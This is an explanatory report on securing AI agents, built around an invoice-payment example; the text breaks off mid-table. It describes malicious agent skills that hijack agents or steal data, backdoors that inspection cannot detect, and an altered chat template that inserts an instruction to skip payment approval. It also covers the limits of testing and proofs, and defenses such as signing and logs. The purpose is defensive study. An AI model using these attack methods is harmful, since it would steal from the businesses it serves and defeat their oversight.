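Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Automated scans flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated test machines that contained fake passwords, then examined by hand the 762 that behaved oddly. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of those collected. This count is a minimum because each test lasted no more than a minute, and many suspicious skills contained triggers that did not fire in that time.

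One actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills. Liu and colleagues classed most of the skills, 110, as data thieves, which mainly downloaded and ran outside code to steal passwords and other data. Another 16 were agent hijackers, which tried to override the agent's instructions, and eight did both. One skill for handling email secretly copied every message to the attacker. If an invoice department used it, every supplier's bank details would be exposed.

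About 84% of the individual flaws were in the skills' plain-language instructions, where a scanner that examines only program code would miss them. The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. The skills may reappear, because *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that attackers republish the same skill under new names.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, also found that theft was the usual aim. Of the 703 malicious skills they gathered from 50 accounts on ClawHub, another marketplace, 81% came from two accounts. Most belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency. A small remainder attacked the agent's identity, its sessions or how it ranks instructions. So far, changing an agent's objectives seems much less common among malicious skills than ordinary theft.

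Guo and colleagues also tested detection tools. The best one designed for skills caught 98.4% of skills with malicious code but did far worse when the attack was in the written instructions. Marketplaces' own checks also miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that advertised security screening. Even an accurate clean scan may not mean a skill is safe to use. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) points out that a harmless-looking skill can tell an agent to download a second, malicious one.

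### Protecting the invoice agent

The invoice company should first separate the files that only people may change from those the agent may change. The agent needs to read its system prompt, payment limit and installed skills, but it has no reason to change them. If its account on the host cannot edit those files, instructions in a malicious invoice cannot make it raise the limit to $100,000. An intruder with administrator rights can still edit the files.

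Memory is harder to protect, because an agent that could not write to it would learn nothing from one day to the next. The company can instead limit what a note authorises. The agent might record that a supplier sends its invoices in two parts, but no note should count as an approval. A payment service that checks each transfer for a recorded approval would ignore approvals written in notes, provided that the agent cannot write to the approval record. Bank details need the same protection, because a false note about a supplier's new account could divert every payment below $10,000 without breaking the approval rule.

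A digital signature lets software confirm that the holder of a secret key approved a file and that the file hasn't changed since. If the agent's software rejects unsigned settings, an intruder who adds a zero to the limit also needs the finance manager's key, which should be on another machine. An old file keeps its valid signature, so if the limit was once $100,000, an intruder could put that file back unless the software also checks its version. Signatures also cannot show that a file's contents are safe. Amazon's own release process sent out the altered Q extension, and a signature added at the end of that process would have covered the malicious code too.

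A version history shows what changed, when and under whose account, and makes an earlier prompt or setting easy to restore. Restoring memory is harder. Suppose a false note enters on the 3rd of the month and a clerk notices it on the 20th. Deleting that note may leave copies behind, as the experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest. Restoring the memory from the 2nd removes every copy but also discards more than two weeks of useful notes, unless someone checks those notes one by one. Neither method recovers money the agent has already sent.

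Review by a second person should catch an extra zero in the limit or a missing line in the system prompt, but only if the software refuses unreviewed changes. Someone bypassed xAI's existing review process, and Amazon's attacker used the stolen token to add code directly. For skills, the reviewer has to read the written instructions as well as the programs, and the company should then install that exact copy so that the publisher cannot alter it later. A person could not review every note the agent makes but could approve the few that concern suppliers' identities.

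Publishing the prompt suits a chatbot with millions of users, because some of them will look for odd instructions. For the invoice company it would probably do more harm than good, because thieves could read where the limit is and what the agent accepts as proof of approval. The company could show the prompt to its auditor instead, but the auditor would still need evidence that the agent was using that prompt.

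## What verification before deployment proves, and where it stops applying

An auditor who approves the invoice agent wants to be able to say that the deployed agent never pays more than $10,000 without approval. A good test result does not establish this by itself. The statement is justified only if all of these premises hold:

- The property held for the version that the company checked.
- The running version is the same as the checked version.
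- The agent's instructions, tools and surroundings fit the assumptions of the check.
- The checking program and the hardware worked correctly.

Tampering often breaks just one premise, and the evidence for the others can still be excellent.

| What someone changes | Premise that fails | What the earlier check still shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model file, by fine-tuning, editing or a swap | The running version is the checked one | How the old model behaves |
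| The weights in the graphics card's memory | The running version is the checked one, although the file still matches | How the model on disk behaves |
| The system prompt, the agent's memory, a skill or a tool description | The instructions, tools and surroundings fit | How the same model behaves with its old instructions |
| The payment limit or the approval record | The instructions, tools and surroundings fit | How the agent behaves when these records are right |
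| The test program, or the mathematics library on the card | The checking program and the hardware worked | Possibly nothing |
| The training data or weights, before the check | The property held | How the agent behaves on ordinary invoices |

The change in the last row comes before the check, so it isn't strictly tampering, but a backdoor planted at that stage can pass every test.

A correct result from March is still correct in June, but only for the version and instructions the agent had in March. The company has to keep confirming the other premises for as long as the agent runs. If it estimates a 1% chance that each of the four premises is false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4%. Running ten times as many tests before release would reduce only the part of that risk that concerns the property itself.

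### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the company tests the agent on 3,000 invoices above the limit, all without approval, drawn at random from the kind it expects to receive. The agent waits for approval every time. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails on a share *p* of such invoices, the chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of 3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

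$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The bound is therefore about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 such trials. With a bound of 0.1%, a company that receives 5,000 over-limit invoices a year could still average up to five unapproved payments a year.

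The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that real invoices resemble the test invoices. A thief can violate the second assumption by choosing what to send. If a backdoor responds to one nine-digit reference number, the chance that 3,000 random invoices include it is about three in a million. The 0.1% bound would probably still hold on average for ordinary invoices, but it would not cover invoices from a thief who knows the number.

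The bound also applies only to the version tested. Even a short fine-tuning run can change a failure rate abruptly, so the company has to start counting again from zero after any change to the weights or instructions. More generally, Singh (2026) proved in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment can bound the later harm from an adversary who behaves normally until they see an irrevocable approval and keeps access afterwards.

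### Proofs about networks

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester would think of. In a ReLU network, layers multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once we know which ReLUs output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic. A verifier could in principle check every combination of zero and nonzero ReLU outputs, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10⁹⁰.

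*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that handles ReLUs directly. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and it could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method guaranteed to find one or prove that none exists takes exponentially long on some networks. That is the worst case, and many useful networks are easier to verify.

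Most current tools start with a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network could produce. If the final range excludes every forbidden output, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into cases, for example by treating a ReLU first as active and then as inactive, and calculates tighter ranges for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses this approach, came first among 13 tools. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a correct one.

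The competition's networks include ACAS Xu and several image classifiers. One of these, VGG-16, has about 138 million weights, so verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. However, a typical problem concerns a small region around a single input, such as whether a classifier gives the same answer when someone slightly alters one picture. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights was far larger than verifiers could usefully handle. The language models in most agents still appear to be far too large.

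The specification would still be hard to write even with more computing power. It is easy to define mathematically the set of all pictures within a given distance of a particular picture. The invoice rule would need a formula that covers every text a person would recognise as an unapproved demand for more than $10,000, in any language or layout. Without that formula, the verifier has no precise statement to prove.

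A proof may also not hold for the network as it runs on a chip, because many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, while computers round after each operation. Two chips, or two versions of the serving software, may round differently and produce slightly different outputs from identical weights. Ladner and colleagues checked every proposed counterexample with fixed software versions on a fixed type of processor. This made their verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary could get different verdicts on other systems. A proof needs a margin larger than these rounding differences to apply to a deployed model.

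### How far a proof survives a change to the weights

A margin can also cover small changes to the weights. Take one linear layer, in which output *i* is

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i.$$

Suppose every weight *w* moves by at most 0.01, the constants *b* stay the same, and the absolute values of the inputs *x* sum to 50. Each output can then move by at most

$$|\Delta y_i| \le \sum_j |\Delta w_{ij}|\,|x_j| \le 0.01 \times 50 = 0.5.$$

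Now suppose two of the outputs are scores for "wait for approval" and "pay", and the agent takes the action with the higher score. In the worst case, the score for waiting falls by 0.5 and the score for paying rises by 0.5, which narrows the gap by 1.0. If waiting led by more than 1.0 before the change, it still leads afterwards. This holds even if an attacker chose the changes, as long as the inputs are the same and no weight moved by more than 0.01. If waiting led by 0.8, the result might change.

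A calculation like this is useful when someone compresses a model by rounding its weights, and it can also cover some hardware faults. Flipping one of the digit bits in the weight of −0.11 discussed earlier changes it by about 0.008, which is within the limit. Flipping its highest exponent bit changes the weight to −7,168, and even an input of 0.01 would then move the output by about 72.

The bound becomes much weaker in a deep network. Suppose the first layer has 4,096 outputs, each of which may be off by 0.5, and the next layer multiplies them by weights of size 0.02. One output of the next layer could then be off by

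$$4{,}096 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 \approx 41,$$

before we count any change to that layer's own weights. After dozens of layers, the calculated range may be so wide that it excludes nothing. Random errors would partly cancel and do much less damage than this. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights together towards a chosen result, so the company can't rely on cancellation against an attacker. An attacker who can write to the weights also has no reason to respect a limit of 0.01.

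### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Proving how a model will behave is not feasible for most agents, so an auditor might inspect the model for backdoors instead. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inspection must fail in some cases. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

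A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot look inside the model, has no feasible way to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce one, so an inspector could run tests for years without triggering the backdoor.

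White-box undetectability is a much stronger guarantee, because the inspector also sees every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. For one kind of network, finding the backdoor would require solving lattice problems, whose difficulty is also the basis for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, a ReLU network, it would require solving sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern hidden in a few dimensions of noisy data.

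Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to some networks with many layers. Their networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

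The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could help someone get a forgery past a system that compares images. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored model from an honest one, because the two follow almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer shrinks its input 10,000-fold, the distributions differ by on the order of 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors.

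| Result | What the inspector has | Networks covered | What the hiding depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | All weights and training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | No limit on the inspector's computing power |

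None of the white-box results in the table covers an ordinary language model. Another group has extended the idea to language models by scrambling programs so that nobody can understand them, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this technique is still impractical. A different construction places cryptographic functions in a language model's weights. Its triggers are infeasible to find, even with full access to the weights, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) it does not achieve full white-box undetectability. An inspector might therefore detect the backdoor without being able to trigger it.

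Whether a defender can learn a backdoor's triggers also depends on how the attacker installs it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only mislabel training examples. Training on those labels teaches the model a rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training will fail too.

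In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko never found a backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction by the defender. This is encouraging for companies worried about poisoned data, although the defender first needs examples of the trigger. The theorem does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights, which is the method available to someone who tampers with a finished model.

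### What a trusted copy changes

The theorems about undetectable backdoors assume that the inspector has no honest copy of the model. The bank in the loan example receives a single file and has to decide whether honest training could have produced it. If a company kept a trusted copy of the model it checked before deployment, it can compare that copy with the deployed file bit by bit. Any backdoor added since the check will have changed at least one bit, however well its effect is hidden.

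The company has to compare the weights, because comparing answers may not reveal tampering. In the black-box construction, someone who can query both the original and the backdoored classifier still cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. A customer who uses a model only through a provider's interface could therefore have a perfect copy of the original and still not detect the backdoor by sending both models the same questions.

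If the file matches the company's copy, nobody has changed it since the company made that copy. But if the original supplier had put a backdoor in the file, the copy would contain it too, and the two would still match every day. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since an authorised update also changes the file.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company with no trusted copy may be unable to train the backdoor away. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives exactly the same outputs but does not change under ordinary gradient-based training. The company would probably notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

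They also considered averaging the model's answers over many randomly altered copies of an input. If the random alterations are much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the trigger has little effect on the average. But an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can design a backdoor that requires a larger change. The defender can't keep increasing the alterations in response, because the model becomes inaccurate when they are too large.

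Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proposed a method that can provably remove some backdoors without detecting them. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not any are there. One of their examples is a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and relies on the identity

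$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u).$$

The user asks the program for each bracket and then for their sum. If errors in the three calculations are independent, all three are right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes a mistake increasingly unlikely. The program's answer to the original question no longer matters, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting that answer alone.

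Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to machine-learning models. Their method makes no assumptions about who built or altered the model, but the model must meet requirements that the user can check, such as good average accuracy. In principle the method would also work on a model tampered with after deployment, as long as the software running the method was intact. The correct answers must have a suitable mathematical structure, and the proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees.

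The authors call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice. Reading an invoice and judging whether an e-mail counts as approval probably lack the required structure. Comparing an amount with $10,000 and checking for a recorded approval may well have it, but ordinary software can do both without a model.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want AI safety to rely much more on proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that powerful AI should come with a proof that it obeys stated rules, and should run only on hardware that checks the proof and blocks anything without a valid one. David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows whether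 the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof about symbols does not give people the guarantees they need about physical machines. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but a defective transistor in the lander's computer could still have made the software fail. Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. He saw no practical way to know this about a chatbot reached over the internet. He concluded that any such guarantee would require intensive, continuous physical inspection.

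Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems from the start to be provably safe, and that a proof lets people check a design without trusting its maker. He also proposed sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, so that an altered machine could no longer pass as the approved one. This answers part of Dickson's question, but it makes the sensors part of the trusted computing base, and someone has to show that an attacker cannot get around them.

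Omohundro used Rowhammer as an example of an attack on a layer below the one a proof describes. A program proved correct on the assumption that memory keeps its bits can still fail on a chip whose bits flip. He suggested modelling the electrical behaviour of memory and rewriting programs so that they provably avoid the access patterns that flip bits. That might stop Rowhammer if every program on the machine had to comply. The new proof would still depend on the electrical model being complete, and an attacker would look for effects it left out.

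The two sides also disagree about how useful a probability would be. Defenders of the approach point out that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a stated limit on risk, which is what engineers provide for bridges and aircraft. Dickson answers that the limit has to be very close to zero when someone is searching for the exceptions. The 0.1% bound for the invoice agent has this weakness. A limit that covered the thief's best strategy would be more useful, but the world model would then have to include everything the thief could change.

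Hatfield-Dodds doubts that a world model solves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time examining specific threats directly. He also argues that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to real systems. That seems too strong for a small network whose proof leaves a margin clearly larger than the rounding error, but he is right that a proof without such a margin may not apply to the running model.

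The disagreement is narrower for software outside the model. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Omohundro says his main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, and that he would not start by verifying the inner workings of huge neural networks.

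## Detecting altered files with hashes, signatures and logs

Comparing the invoice company's deployed model with a trusted copy would reveal any change, but doing this on every machine would mean copying a very large file each time. The company can compare hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The company calculates the hash of the model it tested, stores it somewhere safe, and later checks that the deployed file has the same hash.

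SHA-256, a common choice for hashing models, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. To hide a change, an intruder would need an altered file with the same hash as the original, and no known method does much better than trying about 2²⁵⁶ files. A dishonest supplier who designs both files has an easier task, but *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) gives SHA-256 a strength of 128 bits against that attack. This means about 2¹²⁸ attempts, still far too many to be practical.

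The trusted hash has to come from somewhere an intruder cannot change. If a website offers a model and its hash on the same page, someone who breaks into the site can replace both. A digital signature on the hash solves this, because the intruder would also need the developer's secret key to sign a false hash.

### Signing and checking a model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing all of them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains how to use it:

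1. The developer calculates a hash for each file. For very large files, they can hash portions separately so that several processors share the work.
2. They put the file names and hashes in one list, called a manifest.
3. They sign the manifest with a private key and store the signature in a separate file beside the model.
4. The user downloads the model and signature, and confirms that the signer is someone they have decided to trust.
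5. The user's software checks the signature with the signer's public key.
6. It recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If they all match, the user loads the model.

The fourth step matters because anyone can sign a model. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, says in the OpenSSF podcast *Signing the Future* (2026) that several accounts on Hugging Face have offered Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that users can't rely on a familiar name. Any of those researchers could have given a malicious model a valid signature.

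Checking a model's hash takes little time compared with downloading the model. One version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue is about 131 gigabytes. A processor that hashes 1 gigabyte a second would take about 131 seconds, and eight in parallel would take about 16 seconds if the disk could supply the data fast enough.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the manifest and that the listed files have not changed since. The model may still have been unsafe when the manifest was signed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) notes that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

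Developers can sign more than a list of hashes. CoSAI also describes signed claims about how a model was made, such as the data used, and about its properties, such as a test score. The invoice company's auditor could sign a statement that the model with a particular hash waited for approval on all 3,000 test invoices. The company would then know which file the result applied to, and nobody could reuse the result for another model. The company would still have to trust the auditor's account of the test. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting a signer whose claims turn out to be false, which helps with later models but not with one already in use.

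Fine-tuning or compressing a model produces new files, which need a new signature from whoever made the change. Attackers can exploit compression, because a model can behave well in its original form and badly once its weights are rounded. Sharif cites research in which such an attack succeeded 88.7% of the time.

Sharif proposes a signed record that links a compressed model to the original and lists the rounding error in each layer, so that unusually large errors stand out. An attack that kept its changes within normal rounding error would still go undetected. The proposal is an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and expires on 2 October 2026.

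### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google worked with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data, on a system that automatically signs models when people upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) called it an experiment and a prototype, but by July 2026 Maruseac described it as running. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* still labels the feature experimental. A draft of OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that the model developer Cohere has also adopted the format.

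There seems to be no public count of signed models. They are probably a very small share of all models, since Hugging Face (2026) alone hosts more than two million public ones. Signing is far from universal even in ordinary programming, where the tools are much older. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined about 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to code) and found signatures on 17.59%. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used the group of methods that includes Sigstore, the set of signing tools that OpenSSF recommends for models.

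A signature also protects only those who check it, and common loading software does not appear to check signatures by default. In the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac said that PyTorch and JAX, two widely used frameworks for running models, might check them in the future. He also listed Ollama, which can download a model when a program first requests it, among the tools that still need the feature. NVIDIA tells its customers to verify a model as a separate step.

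Some sites check the signature and show a badge, but an intruder who controlled the site could replace the model and leave the badge in place. CoSAI therefore recommends that users check the signature themselves, even if the site has already done so.

A company can make the check compulsory on its own machines. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that examines each model before it enters a trusted system, then admits it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. They have published the design without test results, so it is unclear how often staff would have to review harmless models.

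### Proving that an entry is in a log

A user who checks a signature does not learn whether other users received the same model. A supplier could make and sign a special version and send it only to the invoice company. An append-only log makes this harder to hide. It is a public record that people can add to, but nobody can change or remove an existing entry unnoticed. Sigstore records each signature in such a log.

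The log uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Take a log with four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄. The log operator combines them in pairs and hashes each pair, and then hashes the two results together to get a single hash called the root:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}).$$

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the user *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The user hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log. A false proof would require two different inputs with the same hash.

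The proof for four entries takes two hashes, and each additional hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Since

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576,$$

a proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they come to 640 bytes. Sending the hash of every entry instead would take 32 megabytes.

The root changes whenever the log grows, so the operator signs each new root together with the number of entries. A second kind of short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a newer log begins with all the entries of an older one, in the same order. If the operator had deleted or altered an old entry, no valid consistency proof would exist.

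### Catching a supplier who sends out two versions

Suppose a supplier publishes version 2.0 of a model and sends the invoice company a backdoored model under the same name and number. If the company's software loads only models that come with proof that they are in the log, the supplier has to log the backdoored version too. Anyone who reads the log can see two different hashes for version 2.0, both signed by the supplier. This gives the company a reason to investigate before loading either one, although the log doesn't show which is backdoored.

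The supplier might avoid this by persuading the log operator to keep two logs, one for the invoice company and another for everyone else. The operator could produce valid proofs from each log, but the logs would have different roots. If the company compared its signed root with another user's root for the same number of entries, the two would not match, and the operator's signature on both would prove that it had kept two logs. If one log were longer, the operator could not produce a consistency proof between them.

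The public log makes such split views detectable if users compare roots and somebody looks for unexpected entries. Google overstated this when it announced the first stable version of the signing software, claiming that the log makes split views impossible. A supplier could also disguise the special version by calling it 2.0.1, so that a reader of the log might mistake it for an ordinary update.

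Some companies may not want to disclose every release publicly. OpenSSF's software also works with private installations of Sigstore, but then only people with access to the private log can notice a second version.

### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

Someone who steals a signing key can sign altered models in the developer's name until the developer discovers the theft and users learn to reject the key. The damage is greatest when the stolen key is used to certify other keys. In Sharif's proposal, the records for training, release and deployment all depend on a provider's main key, so a thief who had it could forge all of them. He recommends keeping that key in secure hardware and requiring several people to act together to use it.

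Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. A developer logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, lasts just long enough to sign a model. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but a thief can try to take over the account. The log helps here too, because the real owner can spot a signature they didn't make. If nobody watches the log, however, that could take days, and the invoice agent can make a payment in a few seconds.

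An insider with permission to sign can approve a bad model without stealing anything. The signature is genuine, and if everyone receives the same model, the log contains nothing unusual. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again when the developer releases it. If an insider swaps the model between those two points, its hash will no longer match the first signature. This doesn't catch someone who interferes with training, as in cases Maruseac mentions where interns sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting saved versions of the model. Requiring two people to sign would at least prevent one dishonest employee from releasing a model alone.

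Outsiders can get the same result if they reach the files before the developer signs them. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers altered the software before SolarWinds signed it, so protecting the key more carefully would not have stopped them. CoSAI nevertheless cites the attack as an example of a leaked key.

### Files that the signature does not cover

A signature does not cover a file that is missing from the manifest, such as an adapter that an attacker places beside the signed weights. An attacker could also alter the chat template, which formats messages for the model. The altered template could insert into every conversation an instruction to skip approval, and the weights would still match their hashes.

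OpenSSF's format can cover a whole folder, including any templates and adapters the developer puts there before signing. The checking software also has to reject any file that the manifest doesn't list. IBM tells its users to check, before verifying a signature, that nobody has added, removed or changed any files. An adapter from a different supplier needs its own signature, and so does a template that the company has edited.

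The invoice company could therefore sign the complete set of files it tested: the weights, adapter, template, system prompt and settings. One check would then detect a change to any of them. According to Maruseac, OpenSSF plans to extend its format to skills and other written instructions for agents, which should need few changes because the software already treats a model as a collection of files.

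One proposal is to keep all the signed statements about a model in a single document, one per line. Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. For example, a dishonest supplier could remove a failed safety test and leave the successful ones, whose signatures would still be valid. A signature over the whole document would reveal the deletion, but someone would have to sign the document again whenever a statement was added.

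### A file that changes after the check

If a company checks a model on Monday and loads it on Friday, an intruder has four days to replace it. CoSAI advises checking a model after downloading it and again just before loading it. Maruseac says that some users check only once and then keep the model in storage that doesn't allow changes. This can work, but anyone who can bypass the storage restrictions can replace the model without the earlier check detecting it.

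Even when a file is checked immediately before loading, an intruder's program could swap it after the check if a second program reads the file again to load it. The company can prevent this by reading the file into memory once, hashing that copy and loading the same copy. This does not protect against later changes in memory, or against intruders with administrator rights who replace the checking program itself. Detecting a replaced program requires evidence from outside the software, such as a signed report from the hardware.

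### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion reached model files

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that intruders entered part of the company's production systems. It reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), and that it verified its own container images and published packages as clean.

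The statement about models is the weaker of the two, because a company can lack evidence of a change when nothing changed or when its records don't show the change. The disclosure also came early, while Hugging Face was still assessing whether the incident had affected customers' data. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later found no unauthorised code change, container image or package in its software releases, and no writes to its databases from the machines it examined. He adds that these findings do not show that the intruders were unable to make changes.

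There is no public evidence that the intrusion altered any model. Users could check their own files for changes if they had kept hashes from before July, or if their model came with a signature made with a key outside Hugging Face's systems. Other users have to rely on the findings of the company's investigation.

### Legal duties to prevent unauthorised changes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

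The law's duty to report incidents also covers smaller frontier developers, but the threshold for tampering is high. Developers must report an unauthorised change to a model's weights if it results in death or bodily injury. Altering a frontier model to steal money would not meet that condition.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for purposes on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Paying suppliers is not on the list,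 so the invoice agent would probably fall outside the rule. The phrase "third parties" also fits an outside attacker better than a dishonest employee.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance through the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025, but the duty applies whether or not they sign it. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to protecting these models against risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". That list doesn't include modification, although an outsider would normally need unauthorised access to change the weights.

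Neither SB 53 nor Article 15(5) requires hashes or signatures. A developer could try to comply through access controls alone, which would leave its customers with no way to check the files they received.

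## Proving what is running with measured boot and remote attestation

An intruder with administrator rights could replace both the invoice company's hash checker and a second program that watched over it. Measured boot avoids this problem by starting from hardware that software cannot change, and remote attestation lets a distant computer confirm the result.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system, and the operating system loads the agent's software. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it, and sends the hash, called a measurement, to a register in protected hardware.

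No software can write a value of its choice into the register. The hardware joins the new measurement *m* to the register's old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

The register resets to its starting value *r*₀ only when the machine restarts. Suppose an intruder alters the operating system on the disk and the machine then restarts.

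| Step | Register after a normal start | Register after the change |
|---|---|---|
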